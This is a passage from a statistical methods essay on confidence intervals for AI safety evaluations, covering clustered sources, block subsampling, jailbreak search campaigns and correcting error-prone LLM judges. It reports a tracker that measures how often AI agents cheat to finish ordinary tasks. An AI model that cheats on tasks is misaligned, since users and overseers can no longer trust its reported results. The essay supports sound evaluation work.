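When an evaluation has too few sources to estimate how much they differ, the estimate has to come from other data. Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot data and multiplied the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot data came from templates derived from 15 other questions. For ten templates with ten variants each, this correction raised the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the true standard deviation of 9.2. Coverage rose to between 0.93 and 0.98 across the concentrated designs. On SWE-bench, the pilot data were earlier results from ten other systems. Coverage rose to 0.94 or 0.95, even with a single repository, and results from three systems worked nearly as well.

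The repair did not work for scores based on 16 attempts, which count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. The pilot estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. A larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage with ten templates to only 0.82. Qiu suggests that either the pilot was too small to estimate the differences between templates for such a score or the simple formula misses part of the sampling design, but could not determine which. This matters for jailbreak tests because they often count a prompt as broken if any of several attempts succeeds.

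Qiu also found a leak between the pilot and the evaluation in an earlier version of the analysis. Many GSM-Symbolic templates are easier or harder versions of the same original question, and splitting the templates at random within each difficulty level put versions of 28 to 37 questions in both sets. Splitting by original question barely changed the results for single attempts, but it lowered coverage for 16 attempts from 0.80 to 0.76 with ten templates. A tester who builds many jailbreaks from the same harmful requests should keep all jailbreaks built from one request on the same side of the split.

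### What carries over to subsampling

Both experiments tested bootstraps on capability evaluations rather than subsampling on safety evaluations. For a plain rate, the two resampling methods are closely related. With G sources, a bootstrap of whole sources gives a variance of (G − 1)/G times the corrected subsampling variance, which is 10% smaller with ten sources and a third smaller with three. If ten source rates were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would have about 90% coverage with the bootstrap standard error and about 92% with the subsampling standard error. Subsampling therefore removes only a small part of the problem. With two sources there are only two possible subsamples, and with one there are none.

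The correlations and coverage figures do not apply to rare failures. The SWE-bench systems that Qiu analysed solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, so most repositories had both successes and failures. In a safety evaluation with a failure rate of 1%, most sources may have no failures. The normal approximation is then much worse, and intervals based on ten sources would probably have coverage well below 0.85.

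### Scenarios with many runs

Agent evaluations often have several levels of sources. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 15 phone apps and 387 scenarios, such as sending a payment. Each scenario has many configurations that differ in account data, visual theme and starting screen, and the agent attempts each configuration several times.

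To check their intervals, D'Oro and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations with realistic differences between scenarios. Each had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration, or 9,720 runs in total. A bootstrap that resampled only the runs had 17% coverage. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%. The scenarios mattered most because their success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points within an app, compared with 5 points between configurations of one scenario. Rerunning a scenario measures how random the agent's actions are, but not how the agent would do in other scenarios.

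The 17% depends on those settings. In a milder simulation, where the scenario standard deviation was 8 points, resampling only runs gave 60% coverage. With no differences between scenarios or configurations, it gave 86%. The full bootstrap had 100% coverage in both simulations, so its intervals were wider than necessary. One reason is that a scenario's average already includes the randomness of its runs, so resampling the runs counts that randomness twice. Drawing whole scenarios with all their runs, as in subsampling by source, avoids the double counting.

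D'Oro and colleagues treat the 15 apps as a fixed, curated set, so they never resample them. Their intervals therefore apply to new scenarios in these apps, not to new apps.

### Repeated responses to one prompt

When a tester samples several responses to each prompt, the responses to the same prompt share a source. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran four models three times on each of about 225 safety prompts, at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. On average, 14.4% of responses were failures, but 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failure in three samples.

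The two figures together show that responses to the same prompt were strongly correlated. About 65% of the pairs would have had no failures if responses were independent and each model had the same chance of failing on every prompt, compared with 85.6% if every prompt either always failed or never did. The correlation was clearest for the worst model, which failed in 31.9% of its responses. About two thirds of its prompts had no failures, close to the 68% expected if prompts always or never fail and far from the 32% expected from independent responses. Three responses per prompt therefore gave little more information about new prompts than one would have.

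Broadwater then sampled each prompt 20 to 100 times, depending on the temperature, and found that the estimated failure rates of most prompts stabilised only after about 20 to 50 samples. Some prompts that had passed three times failed occasionally. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates risk. This is true of the number of prompts that can fail and the chance of at least one failure in several attempts, but the average failure rate per response has the same expected value with one response per prompt as with a hundred, under the same settings. Sampling each prompt many times is therefore most useful for finding unreliable prompts.

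Some benchmarks avoid correlated responses by giving each item a single score. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, tested for inappropriate use of memories by generating three responses to each item and counting the item as a failure if any of the three failed. This changes the estimand to the chance of at least one failure in three responses. The items may still be related, because a program generated them as variations on a smaller set of themes.

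### Choosing the source

Every item belongs to several groups. A jailbreak prompt has a template, a harmful request, a language and a topic, and the tester has to decide which of these to treat as sources. A large correlation within a group is not enough reason to treat the group as a source. Qiu demonstrated this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that has no source labels. He grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level, and simulated evaluations that used problems from only 12 of them. Intervals that assumed independent items had 58% coverage, and correcting for the design effect raised it to 95%. But when every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and levels, the uncorrected intervals had 99% coverage.

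A group of items counts as a source if it would change in a repeated evaluation. Templates, for example, are sources if the tester would write new ones. If every version of the evaluation would cover the same ten topics in the same proportions, the topics are fixed strata, and differences between them should not widen the interval.

Whether questions are treated as independent or grouped by source can change a ranking. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, is large enough to distinguish models with neighbouring ranks. Of the nine such pairs among the top ten models, the test was too small to distinguish four if the questions were treated as independent, and six if each subject was treated as a source. The count of six applies to predictions about other subjects, and the count of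 four applies to the same 14 subjects.

### Remedies when sources are few

The simplest remedy is a t-interval on the source rates. The tester computes one failure rate per source, averages the rates, and extends the interval on either side of that average by the standard error from whole sources times a quantile of Student's t distribution, with G − 1 degrees of freedom for G sources. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 2.26 with ten sources, 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. The t quantile in the cheap subsampling interval is not a substitute, because its degrees of freedom are the number of subsamples, which is unrelated to the number of sources.

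The t-interval assumes that the source rates are independent and approximately normal. This is reasonable for success rates that vary around 50%, but not when most source rates are zero. For 12 failures in one template, the interval runs from −1.2% to 3.6%, and its upper limit is far below the exact method's 10.6%. If a run has no failures, the t-interval has zero width.

Pilot data can help even when the evaluation has very few sources, if ρ is the same in both. Qiu warns that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark, and it varied between systems on SWE-bench. The pilot also needs enough sources. On GSM-Symbolic with ten templates, most pilots with six questions predicted a relative increase in standard deviation that was between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 questions, the range was from 11% too low to 16% too high. For rare failures, a pilot would need many more sources,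 because only sources with failures provide information about how concentrated the failures are.

When a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero, so multiplying it by a pilot factor has no effect. The tester can instead divide the number of items by the design effect and compute the exact bound from this smaller number. With ρ = 0.6 and 20 variants per template, the design effect is 12.4, so 1,000 items count as about 81. The one-sided upper bound is about 3.6%, compared with 0.30% for independent items. This bound is approximate and lacks the exact interval's guarantee, because the number of correlated failures does not follow a binomial distribution.

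A third option is a hierarchical model, which treats each source's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, often a beta distribution, and estimates that distribution's mean and spread together. Bayesian versions give intervals with positive width even when there are no failures, like the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small evaluations with independent items. With few sources, however, the result depends heavily on the prior for the spread. If a run of 50 templates has no failures, the tester can't rule out that variants of a template always behave alike, so the upper bound could be anywhere from 0.3% to 5.8%, depending on what the tester assumes about ρ.

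Statisticians have also developed corrected clustered standard errors and a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps all the sources and randomly changes the sign of their deviations from the average. Qiu notes that both improve on the basic methods but still rely on the sources in the sample. None of these remedies can provide information about types of template missing from the evaluation.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

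The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models' scores is its average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. The tracker's overview page gives these rates without confidence intervals or the number of runs.

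*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, adds that the 25 scenarios are set in 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario was run five times, but it doesn't give the number of variants. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's score would fit a single cheating run, but Sol's 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios must have had more than one variant, unless Gray Swan excluded some runs.

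The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs for predicting behaviour in new scenarios. Astra's score of 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so its scenario rates add up to 20%. If it cheated in only one scenario, in 20% of the runs, the standard error is 0.8 points when each scenario is treated as one unit, which is as large as the score. If it cheated in 4% of the runs in each of five scenarios, the standard error is 0.33 points. Treating the 2,500 runs as independent would give 0.18 points in both cases. Cheating in only one of the 25 scenarios would also be compatible, by the exact method, with cheating in up to 20% of similar scenarios.

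Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could likewise come from very different patterns of cheating. If it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others, the 95% t-interval would run from −3.4% to 19.4%. If it cheated in 20% of runs in each of ten scenarios, the interval would be 3.9% to 12.1%. Only the narrower interval would exclude Astra's score.

Large gaps between scores are safer to interpret. Faisal gives Gemini 3.8 Flash's score as 62.8%. The standard error of that score is at most about 10 points, whatever the pattern across scenarios, so its difference from Astra's score is at least nearly six standard errors. The order of models with similar scores is much less certain. Since all models faced the same scenarios, Gray Swan could compare two models more precisely by computing their difference in each scenario and applying Miller's clustered formula to the 25 differences. If the models cheat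 in the same scenarios, the standard error of their difference would be smaller than that implied by their separate intervals.

If the 25 scenario rates for each model were published, readers could calculate all of these intervals. They would also need to know which scenarios share an environment, because a flaw in one environment could make cheating easy in all its scenarios. In that case, the evaluation would have 11 independent sources, not 25.

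## Prompts found by search, ordered data and fallible judges

Templates and scenarios have labels, so a tester can sample whole sources. A log of deployed use usually has no labels, but related items tend to be close together in time. For example, a new jailbreak may spread among users for a few days, or a faulty filter may let harmful responses through until someone fixes it.

### Blocks of consecutive items

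Random subsamples mix items from all parts of a log, so their spread doesn't reflect how failures cluster. Politis and colleagues note that such subsamples generally fail for time series. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. In a long log, the variance of p-hat is then three times p(1 − p)/n. A 95% interval from random subsamples would contain the true rate only about 74% of the time, and making the log longer would not fix this.

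To correct for this, the tester uses only blocks of b consecutive items as subsamples. A log of n items contains n − b + 1 such blocks, so 10,000 items give 9,801 overlapping blocks of 200. The tester computes the failure rate in each block and rescales the differences from p-hat as before. Because a block keeps neighbouring items together, its failure rate varies as much as the rate in a log of b items would. In the example, the variance of a block's rate is 2.06 times p(1 − p)/b for blocks of four items and 2.88 times for blocks of 32, while the correct factor is 3. Blocks therefore have to be much longer than the dependence lasts.

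Two conditions replace the i.i.d. assumption of the original theorem. Stationarity means that stretches of the same length have the same joint distribution wherever they start. Strong mixing means that distant parts of the log are nearly independent. If A is any event up to some moment and B any event at least k steps later, the largest possible value of

|P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)|

must go to zero as k grows. If one randomly chosen filter stays in place for the whole log, the data can be stationary but they don't mix, and blocks can't reveal the difference between filters.

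Even when both conditions hold, strong dependence can make coverage far too low. In the block-size simulation by Politis and colleagues, the most strongly dependent series had a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours, and coverage was 41% with blocks of four and 73% with blocks of 32. Blocks, like random subsamples, must also contain enough failures.

### Changing variance and model updates

In *Subsampling for heteroskedastic time series*, Politis, Romano and Wolf (1997) relaxed the stationarity condition. Their theorem for averages lets the variance of the observations change over time, but all observations must have the same mean, and long blocks must have nearly the same variance wherever they start. The theorem also limits extreme values and requires the dependence to fade fast enough.

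They tested this on 256 observations whose random shocks followed a repeating cycle of sizes. With weak dependence and normal shocks, coverage was between 91% and 96%, depending on the block length. With strong dependence, it was at most 85%. Calibration raised this to 92%. It simulates data resembling the original series and finds the nominal level at which intervals contain the simulation's known value 95% of the time.

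The extension adds little for individual failure scores. If every score has mean p, each also has variance p(1 − p), so only the correlations between scores can change. The extension is more useful for daily failure rates, which are noisier on days with little traffic even if p is constant. Each day is then one observation, so a year of logs gives 365 observations rather than millions.

A log might meet these conditions if the model, system prompt, filters and judge stay fixed, the mix of users is stable, and the log lasts much longer than any single incident. If failures are more common on weekdays, the tester can use whole weeks as observations, because each week has the same expected rate.

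A model update breaks the condition that all items have the same mean. Suppose a log has a million items, and an update halfway through raises the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.6%. With blocks of 10,000 items, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37% to 0.43%. It contains the average over the log, 0.4%, but not the rate of either version. The tester should split the log at the update and compute a separate interval for each version.

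Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe similar problems at Pinterest. Their system estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy each day. It measures content on the platform, not responses from a model. They report that daily estimates are correlated because topics shift, policies change and the labelling model drifts. If r_h is the correlation between estimates h days apart, the variance of a seven-day average grows by the factor

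1 + 2 × Σ (1 − h/7) × r_h, for h from 1 to 6.

If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive days and halves with each further day of separation, the factor is 2.4. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the formula for independent days as a best case and check their alert thresholds against past data.

### Prompts chosen because earlier ones worked

Testers often search for failures instead of sampling prompts. They keep and adapt the prompts that caused failures and drop the rest. The failure rate among all the prompts they sent then depends on the search as much as on the model.

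Suppose a new prompt makes the model fail 0.5% of the time. After each failure, the tester sends v variants of the successful prompt, which work 60% of the time, and then returns to new prompts. The first failure takes 200 prompts on average, so the long-run share of failures is

(1 + 0.6v)/(200 + v).

The share of prompts that cause a failure is 0.5% with no variants, 5.9% with 20 and 30% with 200, although the model is the same. A subsampling interval would be centred on whichever share the tester's habits produced. Subsampling in blocks doesn't solve the problem if the tester learns during the search, because later prompts then cause failures more often than earlier ones.

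*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how procedure can affect a comparison between two attacks. One attack led by 32 percentage points on 50 requests, but trailed by 50 points after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. They didn't repeat the complete runs, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

### Campaigns as the unit

A tester can sample whole campaigns instead of prompts. A campaign is one complete run of the search from a fresh start, with a fixed budget, stopping rule and judge. Its result might be whether the search found at least one failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that several responses within one run are not repeated trials of the procedure, which supports using the campaign as the sampling unit.

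Suppose 20 independent campaigns send 500 prompts each, and three of them find a failure. The evaluation has 10,000 prompts but only 20 independent observations. The estimated probability that a campaign finds a failure is 15%, with an exact 95% interval from 3.2% to 37.9%. If no campaign had found a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 13.9%, regardless of how many prompts each had sent.

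This interval describes the chance that another campaign of the same kind, with the same budget, finds a failure. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter one, or how a team with a larger budget would do. The campaigns also have to be independent, which they aren't if testers reuse successful prompts from earlier campaigns. If one person runs all 20, the result applies only to that person's campaigns.

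### Results across attack settings

A search procedure's success rate can depend heavily on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report results for every setting they tried. In one experiment, they ran an attack under 36 settings on the same 100 prompts. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the prompts, the average across settings was 16%, and every prompt failed under at least one setting.

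These are three different estimands. The 81% applies to an attacker who already knows the best setting, the 16% to one who picks a tested setting at random, and the 100% to one who tries them all. The average depends on which settings the researchers included, and the combined rate can only rise as they add more.

The best result also tends to overstate the best true rate, because the researchers select it using the same data. If all 36 settings had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would score about 60% on 100 prompts. To account for this selection, a tester can subsample prompts, keep all 36 results for each, and choose the best setting again in every subsample. If several settings tie for the highest true rate, the ordinary bootstrap fails, but the subsampling theorem still applies. However, with only 100 prompts, it is hard to make subsamples that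 are both large and a small share of the data.

A confidence interval can't make two different estimands comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the analogy of comparing a three-year survival rate under one treatment with a two-year rate under another. A larger sample would make the difference statistically significant without making the comparison meaningful.

### When the judge is wrong

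So far, every score has been correct. In practice, a judge misses some failures and flags some harmless responses. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a real failure, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a response that is not one. Real failures make up a share p of responses, and the judge flags them at a rate equal to its sensitivity. The remaining 1 − p are harmless, and the judge flags them at a rate of 1 − specificity. Therefore

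observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

If the true failure rate p is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, the judge correctly flags 0.09% of all responses and wrongly flags about 0.50%. The observed rate is about 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of flagged responses are harmless.

Adding more items only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The table shows the exact interval for a typical number of flagged responses, and how often such intervals contain the true failure rate of 0.1%.

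| Items | Typical number flagged | 95% interval | Coverage of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.22% to 1.30% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.45% to 0.76% | below 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 590 | 0.54% to 0.64% | below 0.1% |

When failures are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would change the observed rate by only 0.01 points. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and they check sudden rises in the measured rate before trusting them.

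Search makes a judge's false positives more damaging. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses to a request 39.5% of the time. A search that stops at the first flagged response could therefore report a successful attack when the model never failed.

### 96.0% or 2.7%

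The same study, from October 2026, gives an extreme example of scoring methods disagreeing. It applied one class of tests to 50 harmful requests on each of three open models, for a total of 150 cases. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0% (144 cases). A rubric-based judge, Qwen3-30B with written criteria for refusal, specificity and convincingness, gave 2.7% (four cases). This class ranked first of the study's eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric.

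Sampling error can't explain the gap. If the 150 cases were independent, the exact intervals would be 91.5% to 98.5% and 0.7% to 6.7%. The researchers reviewed 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only restated the request, which avoids refusal phrases without helping. But they hadn't validated the rubric-based judge in this setting either, so 2.7% may not be the true rate.

A judge that agrees well with human raters on other data may still be inaccurate on the responses being evaluated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial tests, and found that accuracy often fell to near chance. The comparison shows that error rates can change with the model and the type of test. It doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on all responses, because human raters labelled only those that another judge had flagged, which concentrated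 the sample on difficult cases.

### Correction from a human-labelled sample

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation above for p removes the bias:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the example, this gives (0.59% − 0.50%)/0.895 = 0.1%. In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that includes the resulting uncertainty. If humans labelled m_1 failures and m_0 harmless responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

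(O(1 − O)/n + p² × S(1 − S)/m_1 + (1 − p)² × C(1 − C)/m_0)/(S + C − 1)²,

where O is the observed rate, S the sensitivity and C the specificity. The first term comes from the evaluation, and the other two from the calibration sample.

Suppose the evaluation has 100,000 responses and the calibration sample has 100 failures and 1,000 harmless responses. The first term alone gives a standard error of 0.03 percentage points and a normal interval from 0.05% to 0.15%. With all three terms, the standard error is 0.25 points and the upper limit rises to about 0.6%. Ignoring the calibration sample's uncertainty therefore makes the interval about nine times too narrow. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from specificity, because the 1,000 harmless responses include only about five false positives.

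Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels. Its coverage was close to 95%, while the uncorrected interval's coverage was almost zero for most true rates. But they varied the true rate in steps of five percentage points, so the results don't show how well the interval works at 0.1%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same three sources of variance to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. Their bound on the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model includes an error term that approaches zero only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact intervals as an improvement.

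A more cautious upper bound uses the fact that p can't exceed the observed rate divided by the judge's sensitivity. If the judge flags 590 of 100,000 responses, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval for the observed rate is 0.64%. If it caught 90 of 100 known failures, the lower limit for its sensitivity is 82%. Dividing 0.64% by 82% gives an upper bound of 0.78% for p. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound holds at least 95% of the time if both samples are random. The bound is far above 0.1% because it treats every flagged response as a possible failure.

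### Whether the judge helps at all

Human labels may be more useful for measuring p directly than for correcting a judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses for the same number of randomly chosen responses. By their formula, the corrected estimate in the example has about six times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, even with unlimited judged responses. A judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 0.07% to do better than the human labels.

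Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. It adjusts the failure rate among the human-labelled responses according to how the judge's flag rate on those responses differs from its flag rate on all responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method and a closely related one gave intervals 3 to 15 times shorter than the correction above. But in the rare-failure example, even unlimited judged responses would make the variance only about 14% lower than with human labels alone, because the judge's flags correlate only weakly with real failures.

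Resampling also has to include both data sets. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, resamples its test tasks and its human-labelled responses together. A subsampling interval could draw the same fraction of each. But if the judge gave five false positives among 1,000 harmless calibration responses, about 59% of subsamples of 100 would contain none. Subsampling therefore has the same weakness with rare false positives as with rare failures.

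The correction also requires the judge to have the same error rates on the calibration sample as in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the share of failures need not be the same in both, so a tester can include extra failures in the calibration sample to estimate sensitivity. Reusing a calibration sample from another model is riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity + specificity − 1 for one judge on biology questions and found 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. In biology, a comparison that used one calibration sample for both models put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence.

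Dobi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. They also recheck the labelling model after every update, since a new version may have different error rates.
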